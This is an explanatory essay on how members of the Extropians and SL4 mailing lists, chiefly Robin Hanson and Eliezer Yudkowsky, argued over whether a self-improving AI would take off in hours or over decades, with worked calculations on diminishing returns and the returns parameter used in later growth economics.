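# Objections to fast recursive self-improvement on the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists

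## The mailing lists and the claim the sceptics disputed

The Extropians list and SL4 were email discussion lists for transhumanists, people who think that technology can and should extend human lifespan, health and intelligence beyond their present limits. From the second half of the 1990s, members argued about what would happen if someone built an artificial intelligence that could improve its own design. Some expected such a program to go from modest ability to far beyond any human within months, perhaps within hours. Others expected this to take years or decades, or expected the program's progress to stall. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, took opposite sides on the Extropians list in 1998 and debated the question again at greater length in late 2008.

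### The two lists

Max More, a philosopher, and Tom Bell, who wrote under the name Tom Morrow, founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, according to *The Subculture*, an account of the movement's early years. The institute's email list followed in 1991. By October 1996 More was the institute's president and David McFadzean managed the list. In *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, McFadzean (1996) posted the welcome message that new subscribers received. The list's topics included artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, cryonics, space colonies, libertarian politics and the economics of accelerating change. One rule described the list as a place for new information and "not as a forum for debating the basics". Anyone who argued for dying a natural death at sixty could expect other members to refute the argument and then ignore them.

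That rule probably shaped the argument over self-improving AI. Subscribers who thought the subject absurd had little reason to stay, so the objections came mostly from people who shared the other subscribers' hopes. More wrote in a later comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress that the participants included Hanson, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Hal Finney, a programmer who afterwards worked on Bitcoin.

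SL4 was Yudkowsky's own list. Its first message went out on 6 February 2000, five months before the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where he became a research fellow (both dates are from Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*). He had tried a similar list a year earlier. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians list its original parent and passed on a complaint that Extropians members talked too little about what to do now. The name SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for how far a future technology lies beyond what a listener already finds normal. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former subscriber remembers general-purpose AI as the biggest subject on SL4.

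Members of the new list were as impatient with beginners as those of the old one. Yudkowsky wrote in a February 2002 notice, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, that SL4 usually preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". According to SL4's own page, there was "considerable overlap" between the regulars of the two groups' chat rooms.

Much of this survives. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable copy, covers about 256,000 messages. The cryptographer Wei Dai explained in a comment under *AI Risk and Opportunity* that he had mirrored an archive, which includes posts from 1996 and 1997. Readers can follow the arguments in these archives but cannot work out how many members held each opinion, because a few members wrote a great deal and an unknown number read without writing.

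### The loop

The idea was older than either list. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called it the Singularity and expected it between 2005 and 2030. He described it as the point at which minds greater than human ones drive progress and start to create still greater minds on ever shorter time scales. His essay was the standard text for the Extropians.

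The claim that members disputed describes a loop. An AI examines its own design, finds a change that would make it work better, and makes the change. Because it is now more capable, it is better at finding the next change, and it repeats the process. For example, a program might waste most of its running time on a clumsy search through its own memory. It detects this, writes a faster search, and uses the time saved to look for other faults, some of which it could not have found before.

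The dispute was entirely about the fourth step, since existing software could already do a version of the first three. An optimising compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the chip, finds wasteful passages and rewrites them, and it can do this to its own code. This makes the compiler faster but gives it no new methods of optimisation, and after a pass or two the methods it has can't improve the code any further.

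*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which a system improves its own ability to improve itself further. A *seed AI*, Yudkowsky's term, is an AI built to understand and redesign itself, starting below human level. A *hard takeoff* is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman ability within minutes to months, and a *soft takeoff* is the same rise over years or decades. Vinge used both takeoff terms in a message that Hanson relayed to the Extropians list on 16 September 1998, part of a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), but he gave no durations. Those come from later usage, such as LessWrong's *AI takeoff* page, which gives "minutes, days, or months" for a hard takeoff.

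A person could expect superhuman machines and still reject the loop. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, complained to SL4 about the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who at the time predicted superhuman AI for 2029 but no break in human understanding until 2040. Yudkowsky had asked him why machines that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil replied that this was another reason to expect Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, to continue. Kurzweil thus expected clever machines to help keep the old curve going, while Yudkowsky expected them to replace the process that had produced it.

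### How fast

On 18 September 1998 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he believed he could have an AI of more than human scientific ability running within five years, given computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The Singularity would then follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later", as Finney and colleagues quote him.

The estimate covers more than the software loop. Yudkowsky based it on his "amateur's grasp of fast infrastructures", chiefly the molecular manufacturing that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed, and said he was relying on Drexler for the physics. The one-hour figure therefore depends on a technology that nobody had built, in a field where Yudkowsky disclaimed any authority.

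His reason for expecting speed from AI in particular is easier to assess. Six days earlier, in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) had compared two ways of getting greater intelligence. Enhancing people is a two-stage cycle in which technology improves a mind and that mind must then improve the technology. The surgical methods he had in mind needed years of lead time and would have to begin in infancy to work well. An AI that rewrites itself has a one-stage cycle, since it is both the improver and the thing improved. This is a sound reason to expect AI to be the faster route, but it does not establish how fast, because a single stage can still take a long time.

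By the end of 2001, list members with other views had to respond to the hard takeoff. In *how shall the singularity take off?*, Spike Jones (2001) called it "perhaps the most well-known model" and asked members to try writing equations for the alternatives. He wondered whether the growth equation might contain a term that had always been zero at historical rates of progress. His example was a misguided AI that tried to stop the growth of other AIs, as some people try to stop the growth of knowledge. The result would be a soft takeoff or a series of failed takeoffs.

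### The case in the 2002 paper

The fullest statement of the period is a very long paper rather than a list post. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) is mostly about how a mind might work, and its last part discusses what would follow if somebody built one.

The argument depends on a distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Human culture improves itself weakly. Knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, so it accumulates faster and faster, but human brains have stayed much the same for fifty thousand years. Biological evolution is also weak, because a roughly constant process of selection acts on a changing stock of genes. A seed AI would improve itself strongly, since its improvements would feed back into the intelligence that makes them. Yudkowsky knew of no process, natural or artificial, that had ever done this fully. He concluded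 that the exponential growth of culture could set neither a minimum for the AI's early progress nor a maximum for its later progress.

He expected early progress to be poor. A young AI would understand only small parts of itself, and could improve them only where its programmers had supplied a simple measure of success. Later it might do much of the work, though overall progress would still depend on the programmers' creativity. After that it would make the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but less well. The loop itself would begin only after this stage, with what he called open-ended self-improvement, when the improvements an AI can see at one level of ability are enough to raise it to the next, where it can see new ones. He warned readers not to treat self-improvement as a way to avoid the problem of building a general intelligence.

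Yudkowsky's main reason for thinking an AI could get to that point was that if people can program an AI up to human level, it would be "the height of biological chauvinism" to insist that an AI of equal ability could never learn to do the same programming. He also thought an AI might get there before reaching human level. A human programmer, he wrote, is like a painter with no visual cortex, because people have no sense organ for code. Designers could give an AI a built-in perception of program structure, much as people have for scenes. Its chips would run billions of sequential steps per second, compared with about 200 for a neuron. A project with an important result might also attract the money to buy hundreds of times more computing power, which could not be added to a brain.

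Another argument is that it would be a coincidence for AI progress to stop at the human level. Humans are as intelligent as they are because they were the first species to cross the threshold for rapid cultural growth, and nothing marks that level as a natural ceiling. For AI to reach it and stay there, every way of improving it further would have to stop working at that same level. The argument is persuasive on this point but much weaker on pace, because AI could still take thirty years to pass the human level.

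Yudkowsky recognised the gap, writing that what mattered was the size of an improvement together with all the improvements it triggers, as with a row of dominoes, where everything depends on the spacing. He gave no equation, but a simple one shows how much the spacing matters. Suppose each improvement leads to further improvements *k* times its own size. One unit of improvement then produces a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. The total is 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9, and it has no limit if *k* is 1 or more. Nobody in 2002 had measured *k*, and even a known value would leave open how long each round takes, which is what separates a hard takeoff from a soft one. Yudkowsky wrote that "we have no idea" where open-ended self-improvement begins, and that he had no idea how fast things would go afterwards, which is much more cautious than the estimate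 of one hour to one year.

### The sceptics

The members who objected disputed how fast recursive self-improvement would proceed or what route would lead to it. Most of them were not sceptical about AI in general, and several expected very powerful machines.

Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, granted in September 1998 that if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at their existing rate, output might double every two years or so, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. He doubted that this was fast enough for the scenario Vinge had described, and he wanted to see an argument for anything faster. More had included "Boundless Expansion" and "Intelligent Technology" among the five principles of Extropian philosophy, so he is unlikely to have objected to the outcome Vinge described. But Hanson reported, in the posts by Finney and colleagues, that More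 also disputed Vinge's timing.

Eugene Leitl, a frequent poster, also thought machine intelligence was achievable. He disagreed about how to achieve it, particularly about whether people could write a mind by hand as readable code that the mind could then rewrite.

Ben Goertzel was building an AI system, Novamente, and was an editor of the volume for which Yudkowsky wrote his 2002 paper. Goertzel (2002), in *RE: Seed AI (was: How hard a Singularity?)*, accepted that an AI could acquire abstract ways of thinking. He expected much of this to happen implicitly, as the AI and people interacted in shared environments, which would give people a larger role than if a program worked alone on its source code. Christian Szegedy argued on SL4 years before he became well known for his research on neural networks at Google. His later career makes it unlikely that he thought powerful AI was impossible.

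These critics and others pointed to several places where the loop might slow down or fail. The easy improvements may come first, so each later one takes more effort. A mind may be too complicated for anyone, including its owner, to redesign safely. Members argued over this objection in a February 2002 thread. Vinge had already ranked a failure to manage the complexity of software as the second most likely outcome, after a very hard takeoff, in a September 1998 message. An AI may have to learn much of what it needs from people, at a pace they can keep up with. Each turn of the loop may be slow, because changes take time to test and a better design may have to wait for better hardware. There was also no working seed AI. The nearest thing to one was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb.

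## The objection that easy improvements come first

*Diminishing returns* means that each further improvement takes more effort than the last, because people make the easy ones first. Hanson thought an AI improving itself would run into diminishing returns as everyone else does. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on the Extropians list for three weeks in September 1998. Part of the exchange is out of order in the archive because Yudkowsky accidentally sent several of his answers to Hanson alone and forwarded them later.

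### More's doubt and Yudkowsky's model

The argument grew out of a discussion of Vinge's essay. On 7 September Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, wrote that the central issue was timing. He said most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants might build superhuman AI in the next billion years, but Vinge expected it within a few decades and thought it would transform the world a few years later. Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster, and he thought history was evidence against this. Progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of the brain, while computers had become much faster over the last century with little effect on the rate of progress.

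Unlike most people who resisted Vinge's idea, More had no doubt that AI would reach human level. But he doubted that it would move from there "immediately to drastically superintelligent thinkers". Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, quoted this to the list the same evening and called it the best objection anyone had raised. He said that trying to answer it had led him to write *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his long design document for a seed AI.

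His answer used a model with three quantities. *Power* is the hardware's raw processing power. *Efficiency*, which he later called optimization, is how much intelligence the AI gets out of a given amount of power. *Intelligence* is what the AI can do, most importantly here its ability to write code. Power and efficiency together determine intelligence, and a more intelligent AI can make its own code more efficient, so the loop can run on fixed hardware.

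Whether self-improvement continues depends on the size of the gains. Yudkowsky used the term "Transcend Point" for the stage at which each gain in intelligence adds enough efficiency to produce another gain large enough to continue the process. Before that point, the AI gets stuck at what he called a bottleneck. He guessed that the main bottleneck would be architecture, the overall design of the program. He thought an AI would stall if it could not understand its own architecture, but would quickly surpass the human level if it could.

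He added a calculation in which a worse first design lets the seed AI make a larger jump in intelligence once it learns to fix that design. If its programmers did a clumsy job, the AI might need a hundred times the processing power of a human brain just to run slowly and badly. Once it had rewritten itself to be as efficient as a brain, its old level of intelligence would occupy only 1% of its hardware, and it could use the other 99% to become more intelligent. If the programmers did a good job and the AI needed only a tenth of a brain's power, it would have no such reserve. It might stay at the human level for years, though he put the upper limit at ten.

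Yudkowsky also raised, and rejected, an argument that AIs would stop improving near the human level. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mark a bottleneck that any mind would meet. But a brain doesn't redesign itself, so he thought human intelligence was weak evidence of where a program that does would stop.

### Lessons from past growth

The next day Hanson asked what Yudkowsky based his conclusions on, if not comparison with other cases of growing intelligence. Hanson considered humanity the obvious case. A six-year-old calls people smart if they know a lot and can do a lot, and by that standard, he argued, people are far more intelligent than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago.

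Hanson drew three lessons from this history. Smarter creatures find any given improvement easier to make, but they also try the easy and valuable improvements first, and these two effects work against each other. Growth is social, because a whole world economy improves together rather than a single creature improving itself. And big, easy improvements are very rare, so most growth comes from many small ones. He thought experience with writing AI programs supported much the same lessons. He therefore questioned why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of big, easy improvements in its own design.

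Yudkowsky immediately answered that he was not reasoning from comparisons: "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He wrote that evolution improving people was a case of "A" being optimized by "B", while a seed AI would be "C" optimized by "C", which had no examples in nature. He also disputed the history, arguing that progress looked gradual over the last fifty thousand years, but that over longer periods evolution had mostly stood still and then leapt, as with the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. AI research seemed to him to have followed the same pattern, with a few big ideas among a vast number of failures. He did expect a long wait before the seed AI's own leap, while programmers added computers and adjusted the code.

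Hanson (1998) argued in *Singularity* on 10 September that if half a dozen big ideas accounted for most progress in AI, someone could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anybody else. In fact, people need years of reading and experience. Yudkowsky had listed Lenat's EURISKO among the big ideas, but Hanson added that Lenat himself had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big wins. Lenat's next project, Cyc, collected very large numbers of small pieces of knowledge.

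Yudkowsky more or less wrote the page, summarizing five AI systems or methods in about a sentence each. He described neural networks, for instance, as catching a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He said that general relativity also fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. He also said that Lenat was wrong and that Cyc had failed all its major goals.

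The relativity example supports Hanson's position at least as much as Yudkowsky's. A person who has read the two sentences still can't do any physics, because they lack a large body of smaller knowledge. Yudkowsky accepted that small insights matter and claimed only that big ones matter too. That claim is reasonable but too weak to support a sudden rise, which requires an AI to get a long way on big insights without waiting for the small ones to accumulate.

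Hanson's stronger point that day was that even real breakthroughs in history seem to have raised the rate of growth rather than causing a sudden jump in the level. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not increase a hundredfold in a few years. Hanson accepted that growth rates might well rise again, but not that this would produce what he called "AI gods in a few weeks". Yudkowsky replied that evolution had sharply raised human intelligence, which then sped up culture and population growth but had never raised itself. He expressed the difference as an equation, y' = P(y), in which the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone. He meant the equation only to show why other people's comparisons failed, and said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow it.

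By this point, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what could count as evidence. Hanson offered a list that included the evolution of the biosphere, economic growth, animal learning, the growth of cities, scientific progress and the record of particular learning programs, and asked which of these Yudkowsky would accept as relevant. Yudkowsky answered on 17 September, "None, of course." Hanson replied that a technical argument would have to define "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining" precisely. He suggested measuring intelligence by the income a thinker could earn, because a phrase like "a billion times human power" meant little when machines already outdid people a billion times over at arithmetic.

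According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, Hanson still expected in 2019 that intelligence would advance through many small improvements, as biological organisms and industry do. He also thought that human language and culture had come from several modest improvements to the brain, which was how he had earlier answered the Cro-Magnon example.

### The model in symbols

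On 24 September Yudkowsky restated his model, and Hanson translated it into symbols, with *P* for power, *O* for optimization and *I* for intelligence. An AI that spends all its time improving its intelligence does so at a rate C(P, O, I). Similar functions, A and B, give the rates at which it could improve its hardware and its optimization.

Yudkowsky accepted this with small reservations. He held *P* constant because he thought an early AI would be no use at chip research, and he held *O* constant for simplicity. Intelligence then rises in steps. The first step is *C*(*P*, *O*, *I*), the second is *C* evaluated at the new, higher intelligence, and so on. The total improvement is the sum of the steps. A small sum means the AI has hit a bottleneck, and a large sum means a breakthrough.

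In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 25 September, Hanson pointed out that everything now depended on the shape of C. If C is concave, each extra unit of intelligence adds less to the rate of improvement than the one before, and growth is slower than exponential. If C is convex, each extra unit adds more, and growth is faster than exponential, "which may still be very slow for a long time". Many functions are neither concave nor convex, and Hanson asked why a strongly convex C was more realistic.

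A simple example illustrates his remark about slowness. If intelligence *I* starts at 1 and grows at a rate of *I*²/100 per year, which is convex, it takes 50 years to double, reaches 10 after 90 years and 100 after 99, and goes to infinity at 100 years. Convexity is therefore enough for an eventual explosion, but it doesn't guarantee that the explosion comes early.

Yudkowsky's general answer was that any reasonable equation of this kind produces a curve that is "either flat or sharp". This is false as stated. If *y* starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square root, it reaches 36 after ten years and 121 after twenty, and it continues to grow without ever levelling off or exploding.

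His better argument was that a program can't keep improving by repeating the same optimization trick, just as nobody can compress a file down to one byte by compressing it repeatedly. If a round of optimization gives a small gain, the next round will probably give nothing, because the AI is using much the same method. If the gain is big, the AI can use the power it has freed to redesign itself, and might then improve by 10% or more.

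Yudkowsky also argued that steady progress on a human timescale would be a remarkable coincidence, because computers and brains run at such different speeds that an AI's self-improvement should look either instantaneous or motionless to people. He allowed one exception, that human programmers might be unable to work on anything that happened at other speeds. This exception is large because people build the first version, test it and decide whether to continue, so they will tend to choose designs whose results arrive in days or months.

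### The list of ideas

Later that day, Hanson used the 10% figure to state his objection precisely. He supposed that the AI always has a list of ideas for improving itself, with some indication of which are more promising. Each idea either fails completely or makes the AI 10% better. The AI has to evaluate ideas and implement them.

As the AI improves, it implements any given idea faster, and it may evaluate ideas faster too. But a sensible AI starts with the ideas that are easiest and most likely to work, so later it must evaluate more ideas to find one that works, and each takes more effort to implement. If one idea in two works at the start and one in twenty works later, the AI has to evaluate ten times as many ideas for each success. It must then evaluate ideas ten times faster just to keep up its original pace.

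Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should improve faster than its problems get harder. In his comment on Vinge's essay, part of which appears in a later post by Hanson, he argued that this hadn't happened with computer hardware. Computers had made chip engineers much "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's Law, because the engineers' design tasks had become harder too. Average IQ scores had also risen steadily for a century as people found better ways to think and teach.

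Yudkowsky welcomed this as the kind of argument he had wanted to hear. He agreed that an AI at a single level of intelligence would find improvements easy at first and harder later, but he thought Hanson was looking too closely at individual tasks. He pictured a series of AIs, each of which would either use up its potential within a few hours or slow down so much that its run would take centuries. In either case the programmers would change something and start again. He thought progress depended on whether an AI's improvements carried it to a new level of intelligence. He expected changes to the basic architecture to do this, and saw optimization as useful only for freeing up power.

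Hanson saw no difference, because the programmers also have a list of ideas for changing the architecture and try the best ones first.

Yudkowsky answered that he meant the levels the AI pushes itself through, not the versions its programmers try. In *AI big wins*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that a jump in intelligence gives the AI a new list of ideas. If no new list follows, the jump was too small and the AI is stuck. For instance, a program that only knows how to speed up loops will run out of slow loops. But if the time it saves lets it work out how to organise its memory, it has a second list of improvements that it could not have written before.

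Yudkowsky conceded in the same message that each list of improvements would probably show the diminishing returns Hanson had described. Both men accepted this from then on, but they disagreed about whether new lists would appear fast enough to compensate.

### Feedback and the ladder

Yudkowsky needed to explain why new lists of possible improvements had not produced an explosion before. He summarised his answer in December, saying that Hanson's examples all involved roughly constant intelligence and "a total lack of positive feedback". In his view, rising IQ scores reflect better brains, but better brains do not improve evolution, the process that designed them. Under Moore's Law, hardware and even the tools for designing chips improve, but the engineers' brains do not. Progress peters out when a constant ability works its way through a set of problems.

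This was Yudkowsky's best reply to the history, and it gives a reason to think that the past may be a poor guide. But "total" is too strong. Engineers design new chips with software that runs on earlier chips, so part of the gain goes back into the designing. Hanson had already said that a culture can change itself by changing what adults teach the young. Past growth therefore had partial feedback, while human brains stayed fixed. The fact that partial feedback did not cause an explosion is some evidence about full feedback, but not much.

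Yudkowsky answered the point about social growth with a thought experiment. Human progress is fairly steady because society contains many ordinary people, many competent researchers and a genius every few generations. Geniuses age, so no breakthrough keeps building on itself, but another genius eventually comes along to get past any bottleneck. If all physicists had exactly the same ability, they would not discover Newton's law of gravitation until every one of them was a Newton. They would then all remain Newtons, perhaps for centuries, until every one of them became an Einstein. Because an AI is a single mind, its progress would likewise come in spurts followed by standstills.

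He admitted that an AI need not be a single mind with one level of ability, and claimed only that this description fit an AI better than a society. If a project ran many different AIs at once, much of the variety would return and progress would be smoother again.

His last image in the same post was a ladder. On each rung, the climber's arms grow longer, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If they grow long enough to reach the next rung, the climb continues, perhaps to the top. A climber who cannot reach it on the fourth try will almost certainly not reach it on the sixteenth, and has to wait for a person to give a boost.

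This works for the pattern of growth that Yudkowsky assumed. Suppose the climber's reach grows by 10 centimetres in the first hour, 5 in the second, 2.5 in the third, and so on by halves. It will never grow by more than 20 centimetres in all, so a rung that is 25 centimetres too far away stays out of reach. But if the gain in each hour is 10 centimetres divided by the number of the hour, the gains shrink more slowly and their total has no limit. The climber reaches the rung at 25 centimetres in the seventh hour and one at 50 centimetres in the eighty-third. This climber neither shoots up the ladder nor gets stuck. Yudkowsky partly noticed the problem, because he asked in passing whether Hanson would prefer another function.

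Hanson replied on 28 September that an AI could indeed add new items to its list as it progressed, and re-rank the old ones, but so could many of the other growing systems he had named. Scientists who make a discovery see new questions, and a company that enters a new market sees new products. He said this had rarely led to growth faster than exponential in practice. He wrote that there was always a "potential" for such growth, and asked whether anyone had an argument that this case should be different.

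Yudkowsky's argument about feedback gives a reason for a difference but not its size. Hanson's record also leaves room for exceptions, since he wrote "rarely" rather than "never" and had granted that growth rates had jumped in the past.

### A worked example

Hanson's list of ideas can be turned into a calculation, though neither man did this on the mailing list. A step is the time between one success and the next. Each success makes the AI 10% faster at everything, including the search for the next success. Each success also takes more work than the one before, including failed attempts, because the easier ideas are gone.

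If each success needs 5% more work than the last, each step takes about 95% as long as the step before (1.05/1.10). The steps keep getting shorter, and even an infinite number of them would take only 1/(1 − 1.05/1.10) = 22 times as long as the first. No real program could become infinitely fast, so the arithmetic must stop applying at some point, but until then this is a runaway. If each success needs 10% more work, the extra work cancels the extra speed and every step takes equally long. If each needs 15% more, the steps get longer, and the one after 50 successes takes about 9 times as long as the first.

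An AI that gains 10% at a time becomes a thousand times faster after 73 successes. If the first success takes a month, the three cases look like this:

| Extra work for each success | Length of successive steps | Time to become 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Shrinking | About 21 months |
| 10% | Constant | About 6 years |
| 15% | Growing | About 45 years |

Yudkowsky was right that a constant pace requires the extra work to match the gain exactly. If the work grows by any other fixed percentage for each gain, the steps keep getting shorter or longer. Hanson's conclusion therefore does not follow just from easy ideas coming first. It also requires the work to grow by more than 10% for every 10% gain, and Hanson gave no evidence that it would in an AI.

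In the slow case, however, the AI in the bottom row never stops improving. It becomes a thousand times faster within a human lifetime, which is a soft takeoff rather than Yudkowsky's bottleneck. The runaway case can also be slow. The whole series takes less than a day if the first success takes an hour, but 22 years if the first success takes a year. The same percentages can thus describe a hard or a soft takeoff, depending on the length of the first step.

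The percentage of extra work can also change from step to step. Suppose it starts at 5% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each success. The steps get shorter for the first 50 successes. By then the AI is about 117 times as fast as at the start, and a step takes roughly three tenths as long as the first. The steps then get longer, and by the hundredth success a step again takes nearly as long as the first. Throughout, an observer would see quick but unremarkable progress, of the kind Yudkowsky thought would require a coincidence.

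Hanson also gives evidence that several real processes have grown at a steady exponential rate for decades, which counts somewhat against the idea that the balance needed for steady growth is too delicate to last. But in those cases people kept adding workers and money as the problems got harder, and an AI on fixed hardware can't do the same.

Another list member, Billy Brown, came close to this arithmetic in a message that Hanson answered on 15 December. Brown wrote that when an AI raises its own intelligence by 1%, you learn nothing about how hard the next 1% will be. It could be 10% harder, 0.5% harder or no harder at all, and the only way to find out is to try. Hanson replied that this was what he had been saying. With gains of 1%, every step takes the same time if each needs 1% more work than the last. If the steps get no harder, an endless series of them takes 101 times as long as the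 first step, and if each is 0.5% harder than the last, the series takes 202 times as long. If each is 10% harder, the 51st step alone takes about 71 times as long as the first.

Brown nevertheless expected acceleration. He thought that societies' ability to advance technology had lately been growing faster than the difficulty of the next advance. His formula for the rate of progress multiplied the resources per researcher, the number of researchers and their average intelligence, then divided by the level of technology and by communication overhead. Hanson objected that economic growth had not accelerated over the last half century, that Brown was undercounting progress by people who were not researchers, and that the formula left out the increasing difficulty of problems. The last objection seems mistaken, since dividing by the level of technology does make progress harder as technology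 advances, but Hanson had assumed that Brown put that term in the denominator by accident. He asked Brown to try the claims in a specific mathematical model, as economists later did when they wrote a growth equation and tried to estimate its parameters.

### Weak and strong self-improvement on SL4

The question came up on SL4 on 27 February 2002, in a thread about milestones for a seed AI. Yudkowsky posted a passage that drew the same distinction as his 2002 paper between weak self-improvement, in which the improver stays the same, and strong self-improvement, in which the improver also gets better.

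This passage restated the 1998 reply about feedback more carefully. It now acknowledged that knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with "a total lack of positive feedback". It also warned that a self-improving AI might at first grow more slowly than exponentially, so its early growth could be as slow as in Hanson's concave case.

Goertzel had divided self-modification into three kinds. A human brain has fixed low-level learning algorithms but can learn new high-level ways of learning. An imaginary improved brain could also add new neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, or change how its neurons conduct. A still more flexible brain could replace its neurons with something else. In his reply, Yudkowsky counted the first kind as weak self-improvement and the other two as strong. By that standard, a program that learns through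 an algorithm it cannot alter improves itself only weakly, however much it learns. Hanson's evidence from culture and economic growth applies directly to such a program, and its relevance becomes doubtful only when the program starts to change the algorithm.

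## Measuring the returns to research effort

In 1998 Hanson asked why an AI's abilities should improve faster than its problems get harder, and neither he nor Yudkowsky had a figure for either rate. Economists and AI researchers have since reduced the question to one number, the *returns parameter* (*r*), which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. A fully automated loop speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, and the records of AI research so far are compatible with either.

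### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, in which Yudkowsky restated his argument about feedback. He compared an AI that rewrites its own methods of thought to an investor who reinvests the interest on a bond, which makes steady growth exponential. Human engineers had already produced the exponential growth of Moore's Law, so he thought it would be odd for the same curve to continue once the improving computers did the research.

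According to Yudkowsky, Hanson described human progress as a series of exponential phases, each with a shorter doubling time than the last. This fits Hanson's claim ten years earlier that breakthroughs raise the rate of growth.

Yudkowsky still expected a self-improving AI either to peter out quickly or to explode, but he now made the stronger claim that only an "exactly right law of diminishing returns" would take it through what he called the soft takeoff keyhole. He thought such a law was improbable.

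A reader objected that Yudkowsky had just ruled out any quantitative prediction, so he could hardly rule out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky replied that predicting the path of the asteroid Apophis is a different problem from estimating the size of the region it must pass through to hit the Earth. Most of the universe is too hot or too cold for life, and he thought human timescales were a similarly small part of the possible range. The distinction is fair, but applying it requires an estimate of how small that part is, and he had no equation for calculating one.

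### Returns as an open problem

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treated the matter as unsettled and identified the key issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a mind gains when it uses the ability it has to improve itself. He proposed that each side write down its curves of return on investment and state which curves it thinks history has ruled out. The evidence he discussed included human evolution, Moore's Law and the progress of chess programs.

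In 1998 he had rejected all of Hanson's historical comparisons as irrelevant, but by 2013 he was arguing about how to interpret the same kind of evidence. He still thought the same outcome was likely, but his method had become much closer to Hanson's.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as the optimization power applied to it divided by its recalcitrance. *Optimization power* is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. If an AI does all the work on itself and its optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, constant recalcitrance leads to exponential growth in intelligence. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence goes up by the same amount every year.

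The fraction separates the two things that Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about, but it doesn't give a value for either. To find those values, researchers needed quantities they could count.

### The growth equation

The equation they use comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe how research raises a country's productivity. For AI, *A* is software efficiency, which rises when a better algorithm reaches the same result with less computing power. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

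Let *L* be the amount of research labour. The growth rate of software efficiency is then

growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working at the same time get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, for example, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth that a given team can achieve.

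With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero. If AI systems instead do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *L*^λ with *A*^λ in the equation makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β). The returns parameter *r* is λ divided by β, so the growth rate rises over time if *r* is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1.

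The table works this out for λ = 1 and for software that would double in one year at its starting rate.

| β | *r* | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time taken by the ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 32 times the starting rate | 2.8 years |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 4 times the starting rate | 5.4 years |
| 1 | 1 | Unchanged | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | About 18% of the starting rate | 27 years |
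| 2 | 0.5 | About 0.1% of the starting rate | About 1,480 years |

Hanson's list of ideas fits the same scheme. When each 10% gain meant that the next one required 5%, 10% or 15% more work, *r* was about 2, 1 and 0.7, respectively.

Yudkowsky was right in 1998 that full feedback changes the problem. A fixed number of human researchers will slow down if ideas get harder to find at all, while AI researchers slow down only if ideas get harder fast enough to outweigh their growing numbers. But the table counts against his keyhole argument, because although only *r* = 1 gives exactly steady growth, every value from 0.8 to 2 spreads a thousandfold gain over years or decades. Growth also continues when *r* is below 1. At *r* = 0.8, software efficiency eventually grows with the fourth power of time.

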